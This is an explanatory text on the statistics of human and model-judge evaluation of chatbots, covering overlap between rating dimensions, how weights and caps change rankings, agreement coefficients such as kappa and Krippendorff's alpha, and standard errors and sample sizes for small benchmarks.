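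A first check for overlap is the correlation between each pair of dimensions across all the responses. If richness and correctness have a correlation near 1, the two scores carry almost the same information. Factor analysis considers all the dimensions together and tests whether a smaller number of underlying factors could explain the correlations. Petrova and colleagues used it on ratings of chatbots.

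A closely related method, principal component analysis, gives a simple result when every pair of the five dimensions has the same correlation r, with r at or above zero. One combined score then accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + 4r) / 5.

If r is 0.8, the share is 84%, and the five scores mostly measure one thing. The share falls to 36% if r is 0.2, and to 20% if the dimensions are uncorrelated.

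A high correlation does not prove a halo effect. A chatbot that knows the dish menemen can give a correct recipe and say more about it, so correctness and richness may really rise together. A low correlation can also mislead, because if nearly every response gets a 5 for fluency, the scores vary too little to correlate with anything. To test for a halo effect, researchers have to change one quality, keep the others the same and see which scores change.

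The averages in *USR* show why the distinction is hard to draw. In one set of conversations, newly written human replies came first on all six scores, the original human replies second, and the best of the four machine versions third. A halo effect could produce this ranking, but so could human replies that were better than those of 2020 models in every way. The order was less uniform in the other set, where one model scored higher for interest (2.56 against 2.29) and another for continuing the conversation (2.49 against 2.18). The annotators evidently could like one quality of a reply and dislike another.

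Hong and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence that qualities overlap. They trained a model judge to compare pairs of responses on 57 qualities, then tested it on qualities left out of training. On text tasks, it matched human judgements of the new qualities 78.3% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the same model before training. The team thinks this worked because qualities such as naturalness, creativity and engagement are closely linked. Some of the gain probably came from learning to compare responses at all. The judge could also do well by picking the better response overall, if that response usually wins on most qualities.

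Testing whether a benchmark's dimensions overlap requires the score of every response, but the chatbot developers' tables give only averages. Still, the results in *Ming-Omni* are not what a pure halo effect would produce. Qwen2.5-VL-7B led on richness and trailed on the other four dimensions, so the scorer, whether human or automated, did not favour one model on every dimension.

### Which qualities predict a preference

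Instead of asking annotators to rate each quality, researchers can check which qualities the preferred responses have. The *LFQA-HP-1M* team scored pairs of long answers on nine qualities, using software and language models. It then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns the differences between two answers into the probability that people prefer the first:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₉d₉))).

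Each d is answer A's score on one quality minus answer B's, and each w is the weight the regression gives that quality. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), conciseness (0.17), the use of examples (0.12), fluency (0.09), factuality (0.05), specificity (0.04), grammar (−0.04) and relevance (−0.31). If A is one point more coherent and the two answers are otherwise equal, A's chance of being preferred rises from 50% to about 64%.

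The team suggests that relevance has a negative weight because long, overly detailed answers scored well on relevance but put readers off. Overlap between the dimensions could also explain it. The same kind of model judge scored relevance, coherence and completeness, and if those scores tend to rise together, the regression can't easily separate their effects. The negative weight does not mean that people like irrelevant answers. An answer that is one point better on both coherence and relevance still gains 0.28 in total.

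The tiny weight for factuality is weak evidence that people don't care about the truth, although it fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. A small language model checked the claims and may have missed errors, and in many pairs the two answers may have been about equally accurate. About 70% of the pairs also came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where preferences were inferred from the scores that users gave to comments. Those users were not following a rubric, and few would have checked every claim.

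The formula picked the preferred answer 68% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o and about 50% for guessing. The nine qualities therefore explain some of the preferences but leave many unexplained.

### Averaging: Ming-Omni's narrow lead

*Ming-Omni* gives all five dimensions equal weight. The last column below subtracts Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from Ming-Lite-Omni's.

| Dimension | Ming-Lite-Omni | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Difference |
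|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.479 | 4.308 | +0.171 |
| Fluency | 4.907 | 4.765 | +0.142 |
| Richness | 3.498 | 3.828 | −0.330 |
| Appropriateness of format | 4.740 | 4.727 | +0.013 |
| Correctness | 3.856 | 3.741 | +0.115 |
| Average | 4.296 | 4.274 | +0.022 |

Ming-Lite-Omni's four leads add up to 0.441, compared with its deficit of 0.330 on richness. Suppose richness has weight w and each other dimension has weight 1. The difference between the two weighted averages is then

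(0.441 − 0.330w) / (4 + w).

The gap between the two models' scores reaches zero when w, the weight on richness, is 0.441 / 0.330, or about 1.34. Richness then makes up slightly more than a quarter of the total instead of a fifth, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads at any higher weight. If richness counts double, Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads by 4.200 to 4.163.

A developer could reasonably give richness that much weight for an app that explains recipes or school subjects. For an app that answers questions about medicines, correctness should count for more, which would favor Ming-Lite-Omni. If richness still counted double, correctness would need about 2.9 times the weight of an ordinary dimension for Ming-Lite-Omni to regain the lead.

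The choice of dimensions matters as much as their weights. Without fluency, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wins by 4.151 to 4.143. It also wins if relevance is dropped instead, or if correctness is dropped, though then by 0.001. The M2-omni team had no separate score for correctness, so a benchmark without one is plausible. Nothing suggests that Ant's team chose the five dimensions to get this result, but the average does not show that either model is better overall.

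### Weighting and capping: Keye-VL

Kuaishou's team changed the weights according to the task. For questions, correctness counts most, followed by relevance, comprehensiveness and fluency. For descriptions, comprehensiveness ranks above relevance. For creative tasks, relevance and creativity come first, then correctness and comprehensiveness, with fluency last. Creativity counts only in creative tasks. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* gives the order of the weights but not their values, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the totals.

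If a response scores below 3 on any dimension, its total is also capped at 3. Kuaishou's team added this cap to stop high scores on other dimensions from hiding a serious fault, as happened when the shakshuka recipe won on a simple average.

Suppose the weights for questions are 0.4 for correctness, 0.3 for relevance, 0.2 for comprehensiveness and 0.1 for fluency. These weights are invented, but they follow Kuaishou's order. With their original invented scores, the two egg recipes then have the following overall scores.

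| Rule | Short, right (menemen) | Long, wrong (shakshuka) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of Ming-Omni's five dimensions | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Weighted average | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Weighted average, with a cap for any low score | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weighted average, with a cap only for low correctness | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The weights alone rank the correct recipe first. Kuaishou's cap then produces a tie, because the correct recipe is short and scores 2 for comprehensiveness, and the cap limits incomplete answers as severely as incorrect ones. Applying the cap only to correctness would avoid this.

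Any cap also creates a sudden drop in the total. With these weights, a response with 3 for correctness and 5 for everything else gets 4.2, but if its correctness falls to 2, it gets 3.0. That one-point difference in correctness lowers the total by 1.2 instead of 0.4, and two careful annotators often disagree over such a difference.

The order of the calculations also matters. If the team averages the annotators' scores first, two 5s for correctness can outweigh a 2, and the cap does not apply. If the team caps each annotator's total before averaging, the 2 has more effect. The report does not specify which method the team used.

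The four chatbots' average scores on the video questions were:

| | Keye-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | MiMo-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.34 | 3.41 | 2.87 | 3.07 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4.36 | 3.93 | 3.32 | 3.43 |
| Relevance | 4.83 | 4.85 | 4.59 | 4.43 |
| Fluency | 4.89 | 4.89 | 4.83 | 4.79 |
| Creativity | 3.75 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| Overall | 3.33 | 3.31 | 2.72 | 2.75 |

Qwen2.5-VL was slightly more correct and relevant, but Keye-VL came first overall because it was much more comprehensive. On questions and descriptions, correctness would need about six times the weight of comprehensiveness to cancel out that lead. Putting correctness first in the order therefore does not guarantee that the more correct model wins.

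Each of the four overall scores is lower than all five of the corresponding model's separate scores. Fixed weights could not produce this, because a weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest component. Weights that change with the task could in principle, but this is unlikely when relevance and fluency are so close to 5. More likely, the cap applied to many responses. With the invented weights and no cap, Keye-VL's averages would give a total of about 4.15 and Qwen2.5-VL's about 4.09, roughly 0.8 higher than the published figures. The cap may therefore have affected the totals more than the weights did.

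The mix of tasks also implicitly weights the overall score. Kuaishou's team reports scores for eight types of video task, and Qwen2.5-VL leads on five of them, including description and reasoning. If each type counted equally, Qwen2.5-VL would lead by 3.36 to 3.25. Keye-VL leads in the published total because the types on which it did well had more questions or larger margins. The mix may reflect what Kuaishou's users ask for, but then the ranking applies to those users and not to video in general.

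### Scores near the ceiling

Fluency hardly separates the four models in the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report*. On video, their fluency scores range only from 4.79 to 4.89, while their comprehensiveness scores range from 3.32 to 4.36. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores are too close to the top of the scale to distinguish models. If annotators gave whole points, an average of 4.89 means that at least 89% of the ratings were a 5. M2-omni's test has a similar problem with relevance, where GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave its own responses a perfect average of 5.

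A dimension on which every model scores near the maximum raises all the averages and makes the differences between models look smaller, but it can still decide the ranking of closely matched models. In *Ming-Omni*, both models scored above 4.7 for fluency, yet the gap of 0.142 was larger than the gap in correctness and was enough to determine which model ranked first. Few users would notice that difference in fluency, although many would notice a factual error such as a wrong recipe.

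Developers can make fluency ratings useful again by using harder prompts, such as a request to explain a recipe to a child or to write it in a regional dialect. They can also replace the score with a pass or fail and report the share of responses that fail. Adding more levels to the scale would probably help less, because modern chatbots write fluently enough that annotators may find nothing to mark down.

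### Choosing how to combine the scores

Averaging the dimensions equally is simple and easy to check, but it treats a wrong dish and a dull description as equally bad. Weights can correct this if the developer sets them before seeing the results and publishes them. Otherwise, a developer whose model narrowly loses can easily find a reasonable-looking set of weights that makes it win.

It is also hard to say whose weights to use. Mehri and Eskenazi compared their annotators' overall scores with the scores for separate qualities, and found that one annotator put more emphasis on natural wording and another on the use of the supplied fact. A developer could estimate the weights from many people's preferences, as *LFQA-HP-1M* did, but a benchmark with those weights would give factuality almost no influence. It might predict which answers people prefer and still be a poor guide to which answers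 are correct.

A cap makes sense for faults that no other quality can make up for, such as a wrong dish or unsafe advice about undercooked eggs, but not for a short answer. The developer should also report how many responses the cap affected, because a model that is usually excellent and sometimes badly wrong can get the same total as one that is always mediocre.

Reporting the dimensions separately avoids most of these problems. It gives no single winner, but readers can apply their own weights and check the arithmetic. *M2-omni* reports an average of 4.351 for the larger model before preference training, but the model's four separate scores average 4.291. If the separate scores are right, preference training improved the model by 7.2%, not the reported 5.7%.

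## Statistics: agreement and the error of a small benchmark

Ming-Lite-Omni's lead of 0.022 points over Qwen2.5-VL-7B could reverse with different weights, different annotators or a different set of 1,025 prompts. Agreement coefficients measure how much a score depends on who gave it, and standard errors measure how far a result could move by chance if the developer reran the test with different prompts.

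### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same judgement. It can be high by chance when one judgement is much more common than the others. For example, two annotators who each pass 94% of responses at random will agree on about 89% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned passes and fails at random but kept their own overall share of each. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

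Suppose two annotators mark 100 responses as correct or incorrect and disagree on eight of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Most responses pass | Half of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators pass | 90 | 46 |
| Only the first passes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second passes | 4 | 4 |
| Both fail | 2 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
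| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

When most responses pass, each annotator passes 94 and fails 6, so pₑ is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887. Kappa is then (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), about 0.29. When half the responses pass, pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.42 / 0.5, or 0.84.

The low value reflects real disagreement about which responses fail. The second annotator failed only two of the six responses that the first failed, compared with 46 of 50 in the balanced case. A developer who wants to find the bad recipes should therefore worry about the first pair of annotators, despite their 92% agreement.

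### Why fluency scores can have a low kappa

When fluency is near the ceiling, most ratings are 5. If two annotators each give a 5 to 90% of responses and a 4 to the rest, they will agree on 82% by chance. Raw agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Published examples are more extreme. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts the reasoning from court judgments, ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. In the same study, kappa was about 0.9 for a count whose values were well spread. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and all 14 for the other. The second zero is probably a placeholder, because kappa is 0/0, and therefore undefined, when both raters give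 the same single score to every model.

Krippendorff's alpha, another common coefficient, has the same weakness. *Exposía* (2026), a paper on assessing student writing, found that alpha can fall to zero or below when a fault is rare and the raters penalise different texts for it.

Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different pₑ. With two categories, pₑ is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of passes, so it shrinks as the split between the categories becomes more uneven. AC1 is 0.91 for the first pair of annotators above and 0.84 for the second, which ranks them in the opposite order from kappa.

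The dispute is over how to define chance agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) recounts Gwet's objection that kappa's baseline treats every rating as if the annotator had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that no measure is likely to be very reliable when the items hardly differ. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa in small, lopsided samples, but it also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated. The warning seems right, because AC1 mostly rewards agreement that ordinary responses are fine, which is of little use to someone looking for failures.

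*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends publishing kappa together with raw agreement and a measure such as AC1. Publishing the full table of counts would be better still, because readers could calculate any coefficient from it and see how often annotators agreed on the failures. A developer can also make the prompts harder, or mix in a few responses with known faults to see which annotators notice them. The faulty responses test the annotators but do not help to rank models that all write well.

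### Choosing a coefficient

The choice depends mainly on whether the judgements have an order and how many people gave them.

| Coefficient | Kind of judgement | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Nominal: categories without an order, such as types of error | Two, who both judge every item |
| Weighted kappa | Ordinal: scores with an order, such as 1 to 5 | Two, who both judge every item |
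| Fleiss' kappa | Nominal | Two or more per item, not always the same people |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Nominal, ordinal or numeric | Any number, with gaps allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | Numeric | Two or more |

Unweighted kappa treats a 5 against a 4 as the same disagreement as a 5 against a 1. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps as worse, often by squaring them, so that a two-point gap weighs four times as much as a one-point gap. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, raters never differed by more than one level on how easy models were to obtain and run. Kappa was 0.912 with quadratic weights and lower without them. Weighting doesn't correct for a ceiling effect, and the court summaries had a kappa of −0.11 even with weighting.

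Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more annotators. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree. If three people give a response scores of 5, 5 and 4, one of the three pairs agrees. The average share over all items is pₒ, and pₑ is calculated from how often the whole group used each score.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

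Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item with the disagreement expected between ratings from the whole pool, regardless of item. The analyst chooses how much a disagreement between any two scores counts. Alpha also handles missing ratings, which makes it a good default for an in-house benchmark with 1-to-5 scores, a changing group of annotators and an "unsure" option.

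Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, calculated Fleiss' kappa and alpha from the same votes. Three annotators from a group of ten judged each of 400 pairs of conversations with a simulated dementia patient, and could call a tie. Kappa was 0.52. Alpha was 0.59, with a tie counted as the midpoint between a win and a loss, so a tie against a win was a smaller disagreement than a win against a loss. Agreement was 0.78 when the opponent was a small untrained model, but 0.43 when the opponent was GPT-5.4. A coefficient therefore describes a group of annotators judging a particular set of responses, and a developer cannot assume the same agreement when the models are closer in quality.

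The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats scores as numbers and divides the variance that comes from real differences between responses by the total variance. Suppose one annotator gives three recipes 5, 4 and 3, and a stricter one gives them 4, 3 and 2. One version of the ICC measures consistency and is 1 here, because the annotators rank the recipes identically with the same gaps between scores. Another version measures absolute agreement and is 0.67, because it counts the difference in strictness as error. Consistency is enough if both annotators rate every model, but if one rates only model A and the other only model B, the difference in strictness affects how the models rank.

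### What "substantial" means

Reports often describe coefficients in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. These boundaries are conventions with no mathematical basis, and they ignore how common each score is. In the worked example, both pairs of annotators have 92% agreement, but one pair's coefficient is "fair" and the other's is "almost perfect".

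*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 cases of commercial recommendation. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but 93.0% would have matched by chance because nearly all the failures came at the first stage. Kappa was therefore only 0.29, or "fair". In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, average agreement was also 95%, but agreement on the labels was "moderate" by kappa and nearly perfect by AC1 (0.945). A team that chooses its coefficient after seeing the data can therefore influence how reliable its labels appear.

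How high agreement needs to be depends on how the ratings will be used. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough for comparing two models over a thousand prompts, but it is too low for relying on one person's verdict about whether a recipe is safe to publish.

### One annotator or the average of several

Benchmarks usually report averages, which are more reliable than the individual ratings in them. Suppose each rating is the sum of a true score with variance T and a random error with variance E. The reliability of one rating is r = T / (T + E). Averaging k independent ratings leaves T alone and divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is T / (T + E/k). In terms of r, this is the Spearman–Brown formula:

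reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the reliability of a single annotator, r, is 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average rating of three annotators a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6, or 0.56, and that of nine annotators 2.7 / 3.4, or 0.79. Reaching 0.9 would take 21 annotators.

Readers need to know which of the two figures a report gives, because a "reliability of 0.79" could describe annotators who agree well or the average of nine who agree rather poorly. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, reports both. Nine people scored 300 responses on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between two annotators averaged 0.967, and the ICC for the average of all nine was 0.996, as the formula predicts. The responses came from a tiny model based on GPT-2, so the good ones were probably easy to tell from the bad, and few preference benchmarks are likely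 to produce figures this high.

The formula assumes that annotators' errors are independent. Averaging reduces the errors that differ from person to person, but not the errors they share. If none of the annotators have heard of menemen, adding ninety more people from the same background will not help.

Bias that annotators share raises the agreement coefficient. Suppose half of the variance they share reflects the quality of the responses, and the other half reflects a preference for longer responses that is unrelated to quality. With enough annotators, the reliability of the average rating approaches 1, but the correlation between the average rating and quality never rises above 0.71.

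Tiwari's model judges also show that a judge can be consistent and still score differently from people. Two small open models each scored every response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But on average, LLaMA scored about 23 points higher than people did and Qwen about 10 points higher, and more runs would not reduce these gaps.

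### The standard error of a lead

Even if annotators were perfect, the choice of prompts would still introduce error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions the developer could have asked. Another sample would give a somewhat different result, and the standard error estimates how much the result would vary from sample to sample.

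For each prompt i, let dᵢ be model A's score minus model B's. A's lead is the average of these differences over n prompts. If the prompts are independent and the differences have standard deviation s, the variance of their sum is ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard error of the lead is the square root:

SE = s / √n.

A paired analysis compares two chatbots prompt by prompt, which is usually more precise than comparing their separate averages. The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so effects that raise or lower both scores together cancel out. For example, a blurry photo makes the question harder for both chatbots. An annotator's strictness also cancels out, but only if the same annotator rates both responses.

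In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated machine translation studies by drawing thousands of ratings from a large set by professional translators. They measured how often a second study ranked systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. For English to German, having the same annotator rate every system's translation of a document roughly doubled that rate, compared with assigning translations without this rule.

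Ant did not publish the scores for each prompt, so the standard deviation of the differences between Ming-Lite-Omni and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is unknown. If it is 1 point, the standard error is 1 / √1,025, or 0.031, which is larger than the lead of 0.022. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, would then run from about −0.04 to +0.08, so the data would fit a small lead for either model.

The assumption would have to be badly wrong to change this, because the interval excludes zero only if the standard deviation is below about 0.36. By contrast, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's lead of 0.330 on richness would be more than ten standard errors with a standard deviation of 1, and five with a standard deviation of 2. The benchmark is therefore large enough to show that the two models differ in richness, but not to show which has the better average.

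Keye-VL's lead of 0.02 points on 150 video questions is even weaker evidence, because the standard error would be 0.08 if the standard deviation were 1.

### How many prompts are enough

A developer can work out the necessary size before writing any prompts. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the true lead is δ, the test will detect it in four runs out of five. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of prompts is

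n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ².

Reliably detecting a lead of 0.022 when the standard deviation is 1 requires 7.85 / 0.022², or about 16,000 prompts. With 1,025 prompts, the smallest lead the test could detect as reliably is about 0.09.

Miller advises that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a gap of 3 points out of 100 takes 969. The example contains an arithmetic error, because its variances and covariance give 1/12 for the variance of the difference, not 1/9. The correct number is about 727, which hardly changes the advice. But Ming-Lite-Omni's lead is only about half a point out of 100, and halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it.

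For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error with n prompts is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or about ±8 percentage points for 150 prompts, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,025. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. Chameleon won 51.6% of comparisons against GPT-4V's illustrated replies on 1,048 prompts, which is within the margin of 50% and so compatible with no difference.

Ties shrink the margin of error somewhat. In the earlier example of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, counting each tie as half a win gives a margin of 8.5 points, compared with 9.6 from the formula that allows only wins and losses. Miller found a related mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, which used the win-or-loss formula even for tests that award partial marks.

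These margins account only for random error, and adding more prompts doesn't correct a biased sample. Sixteen thousand questions about well-lit web photos would measure very precisely how the models handle those photos, but not how they handle other kinds.

### More prompts or more annotators

Three sources of random error contribute to a lead. The models' true difference varies between prompts, with variance P. Annotators differ in how much they favour one model overall, with variance A. The remaining noise in single judgements has variance E. If m annotators share the work evenly and each of n prompts gets k judgements, the variance of the lead is roughly

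P/n + A/m + E/(nk).

With a fixed number of judgements, the last term is constant because nk is. Adding prompts shrinks the first term, but adding annotators per prompt does not. The table assumes that P and E are both 0.5, that A is zero, and that the developer can pay for 900 judgements of a pair.

| Prompts | Annotators per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.047 |
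| 100 | 9 | 0.075 |

Riley and colleagues found this pattern in real ratings, where rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They used trained professionals as raters and caution that noisier annotators might change the result.

The total number of annotators also has a separate effect, through the term A/m. Suppose the annotators' average preferences between two models have a standard deviation of 0.1. With three annotators, the standard error cannot fall below 0.058, even with a million prompts. With thirty, the minimum is 0.018. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore usually spread the judgements over many prompts and many people, with few judgements per prompt.

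More annotators per prompt make sense when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt, including its writing, review and responses, costs c times as much as a judgement, the best number of judgements per prompt is about √(cE/P). If P and E are equal and a prompt costs nine times as much as a judgement, the best number is about three. Extra annotators also help when the verdict on each response matters, for example if the developer will use the scores to check a model judge.

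Several studies from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology seem to contradict Riley and colleagues. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few, and that a fixed budget could be better used by collecting up to 100 ratings on each of fewer items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough on every dataset they tried, but this almost always required more than ten ratings per item.

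The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. In these simulations, the two models predict how people will rate something, such as how toxic a comment is, and the test compares the predictions with the ratings. A handful of ratings per comment is too few if the aim is to match the spread of opinion on each one. Korn and Welty (2026) draw the same distinction in *Building better AI benchmarks*, where more items help to measure the majority's answer and more raters help to measure the range of opinion. A preference benchmark that reports an average score or a win rate is closer to the case Riley and colleagues studied, but one that claims to show how many users would be happy with each response needs more people per response.

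The chatbot also adds noise, because it can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. Sampling several answers per prompt reduces this noise. In an example by Miller with right-or-wrong questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Marking extra answers takes little effort on the tests it used, but on a preference benchmark somebody has to read each one.

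### Repeated ratings are not independent items

When three annotators judge the same 300 prompts, their 900 judgements are not independent, because the peculiarities of a prompt affect all three judgements of it. If a photo of menemen happens to suit one chatbot, for example, all three annotators will see that chatbot do well. Putting n = 900 in the formula therefore makes the standard error too small. With P and E both 0.5, it gives 0.033 instead of the correct 0.047.

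When each cluster contains k judgements with correlation ρ between them, the effective number of independent judgements is

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is 0.5, so the 900 judgements carry as much information as 450 independent ones. The same correction applies to related questions, such as the roughly six per video in *Ming-Flash-Omni*. If the differences between models on questions about the same video had a correlation of 0.3, the 2,200 questions would carry as much information as about 900 independent ones.

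Miller measured the effect on existing tests with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. It was nearly twice as large on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, but only a tenth larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Underestimates like these seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

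Judgements by the same annotator are related too. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20, with the same raters for a whole batch. In a simulation that ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to tell two models apart by accuracy, but 2,500 were needed when the simulation kept each batch's raters together.

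A developer can allow for both kinds of dependence with a bootstrap, which recalculates the lead on thousands of random resamples of the data and measures how much the lead varies. Each resample has to draw whole prompts, with all their judgements, and whole annotators, with everything they rated. The developer therefore needs a record of who gave each score.

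## Agreement studies: how often annotators judge alike

Two annotators choosing the better of two chatbot responses usually agree on 60% to 80% of pairs. The rate depends heavily on how different the responses are and on how researchers handled disputed pairs before calculating it.

### Choosing the better response

OpenAI's data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses are two early preference datasets from 2022. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts raw agreement in these and similar datasets at 60% to 75%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticises Anthropic's dataset for its simple prompts and for drawing its responses from a few models that now look weak.

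Jin and colleagues measured agreement on 300 pairs of Chinese responses. Three doctoral students, all native speakers, independently chose the better response or declared a tie. The three pairings of students agreed on 76.7%, 78.7% and 80.0% of the items. If ties were rare and each side won half the time, two students would agree on about 50% by chance. The responses came from a pool of 65 models, the largest hundreds of times the size of the smallest, so many of the choices may have been easy.

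OpenAI's benchmark of professional work asks for much harder judgements. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had people from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's, without labels on either. One comparison took over an hour on average. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, but this percentage includes half credit. A verdict H is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders is

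1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

When one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie, the pair therefore counts as half an agreement. If graders chose the three verdicts at random and equally often, this formula would give 56% agreement, while counting only exact matches would give 33%. On that assumption, the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.34. Patwardhan and colleagues consider the standard coefficients less suitable because the verdicts have an order, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered scores.

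Agreement was much lower in a study of persuasive writing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) recruited 288 people online and showed each of them 10 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics, drawn from a set of 50 pairs. Participants had to choose one argument from each pair. They agreed 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. If the vote had split the same way on every pair, the split would have been about 67 to 33.

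That is close to chance agreement between two people, but each pair of arguments received about 58 votes. If alpha is taken as the reliability of one vote, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 58 votes a reliability of about 0.89. The votes could therefore be used to find which argument most participants found more persuasive, but not to predict what the next participant would choose.

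*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets whose prompts came mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, three to five annotators scored each response separately. Zhang and colleagues turned the difference between an annotator's scores for two responses into a preference, and restored the disputed items that NVIDIA had left out of its release.

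| Study | Task | Annotators | Items | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Better response, ties allowed | Three doctoral students | 300 pairs | 76.7–80.0% | Not given |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Better work product, ties allowed | Professionals in the occupation | 208 tasks | 70.8%, with half credit | Not given |
| Bamberger and colleagues | More persuasive argument, no ties | 288 people online | 50 pairs | 56.0% | Alpha 0.118 |
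| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Better response, ties allowed | Four per pair | About 10,000 pairs | Not given | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Difference between two scores | Three to five per pair | About 12,000 pairs | Not given | Weighted kappa 0.389 |

The tasks differ too much for the rows to rank the annotators by skill. The doctoral students would probably have agreed less often if they had compared two arguments for the same plastics ban, written by the same system. In *GDPval*, too, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work graders could most easily tell from a professional's.

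### Correctness and style

Many people assume that annotators agree more about correctness than about style, since a fact is either right or wrong and taste varies. The best support for this comes from *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), in which specialists in linguistics read conversations between a chatbot and a model playing the user, and marked which of eight faults the chatbot's responses had. In English, Chinese, French and Portuguese, two annotators read the same 100 conversations. The table gives the averages for the four languages.

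| Fault | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 95.3% | 0.80 |
| Unsafe content | 95.5% | 0.65 |
| Lack of common sense | 95.5% | 0.56 |
| Unclear text | 88.0% | 0.51 |
| Lack of empathy | 93.0% | 0.45 |
| Incoherence | 79.8% | 0.42 |
| Irrelevance | 82.5% | 0.35 |
| Repetition | 83.0% | 0.34 |

Average raw agreement was just over 89%. For repetition, it ranged from 74% in Portuguese to 97% in French. False claims and lack of common sense had similar raw agreement, but their alphas were far apart because annotators rarely saw a lack of common sense. False claims had the highest alpha by a wide margin. Annotators could look up facts, which was not possible for empathy or repetition.

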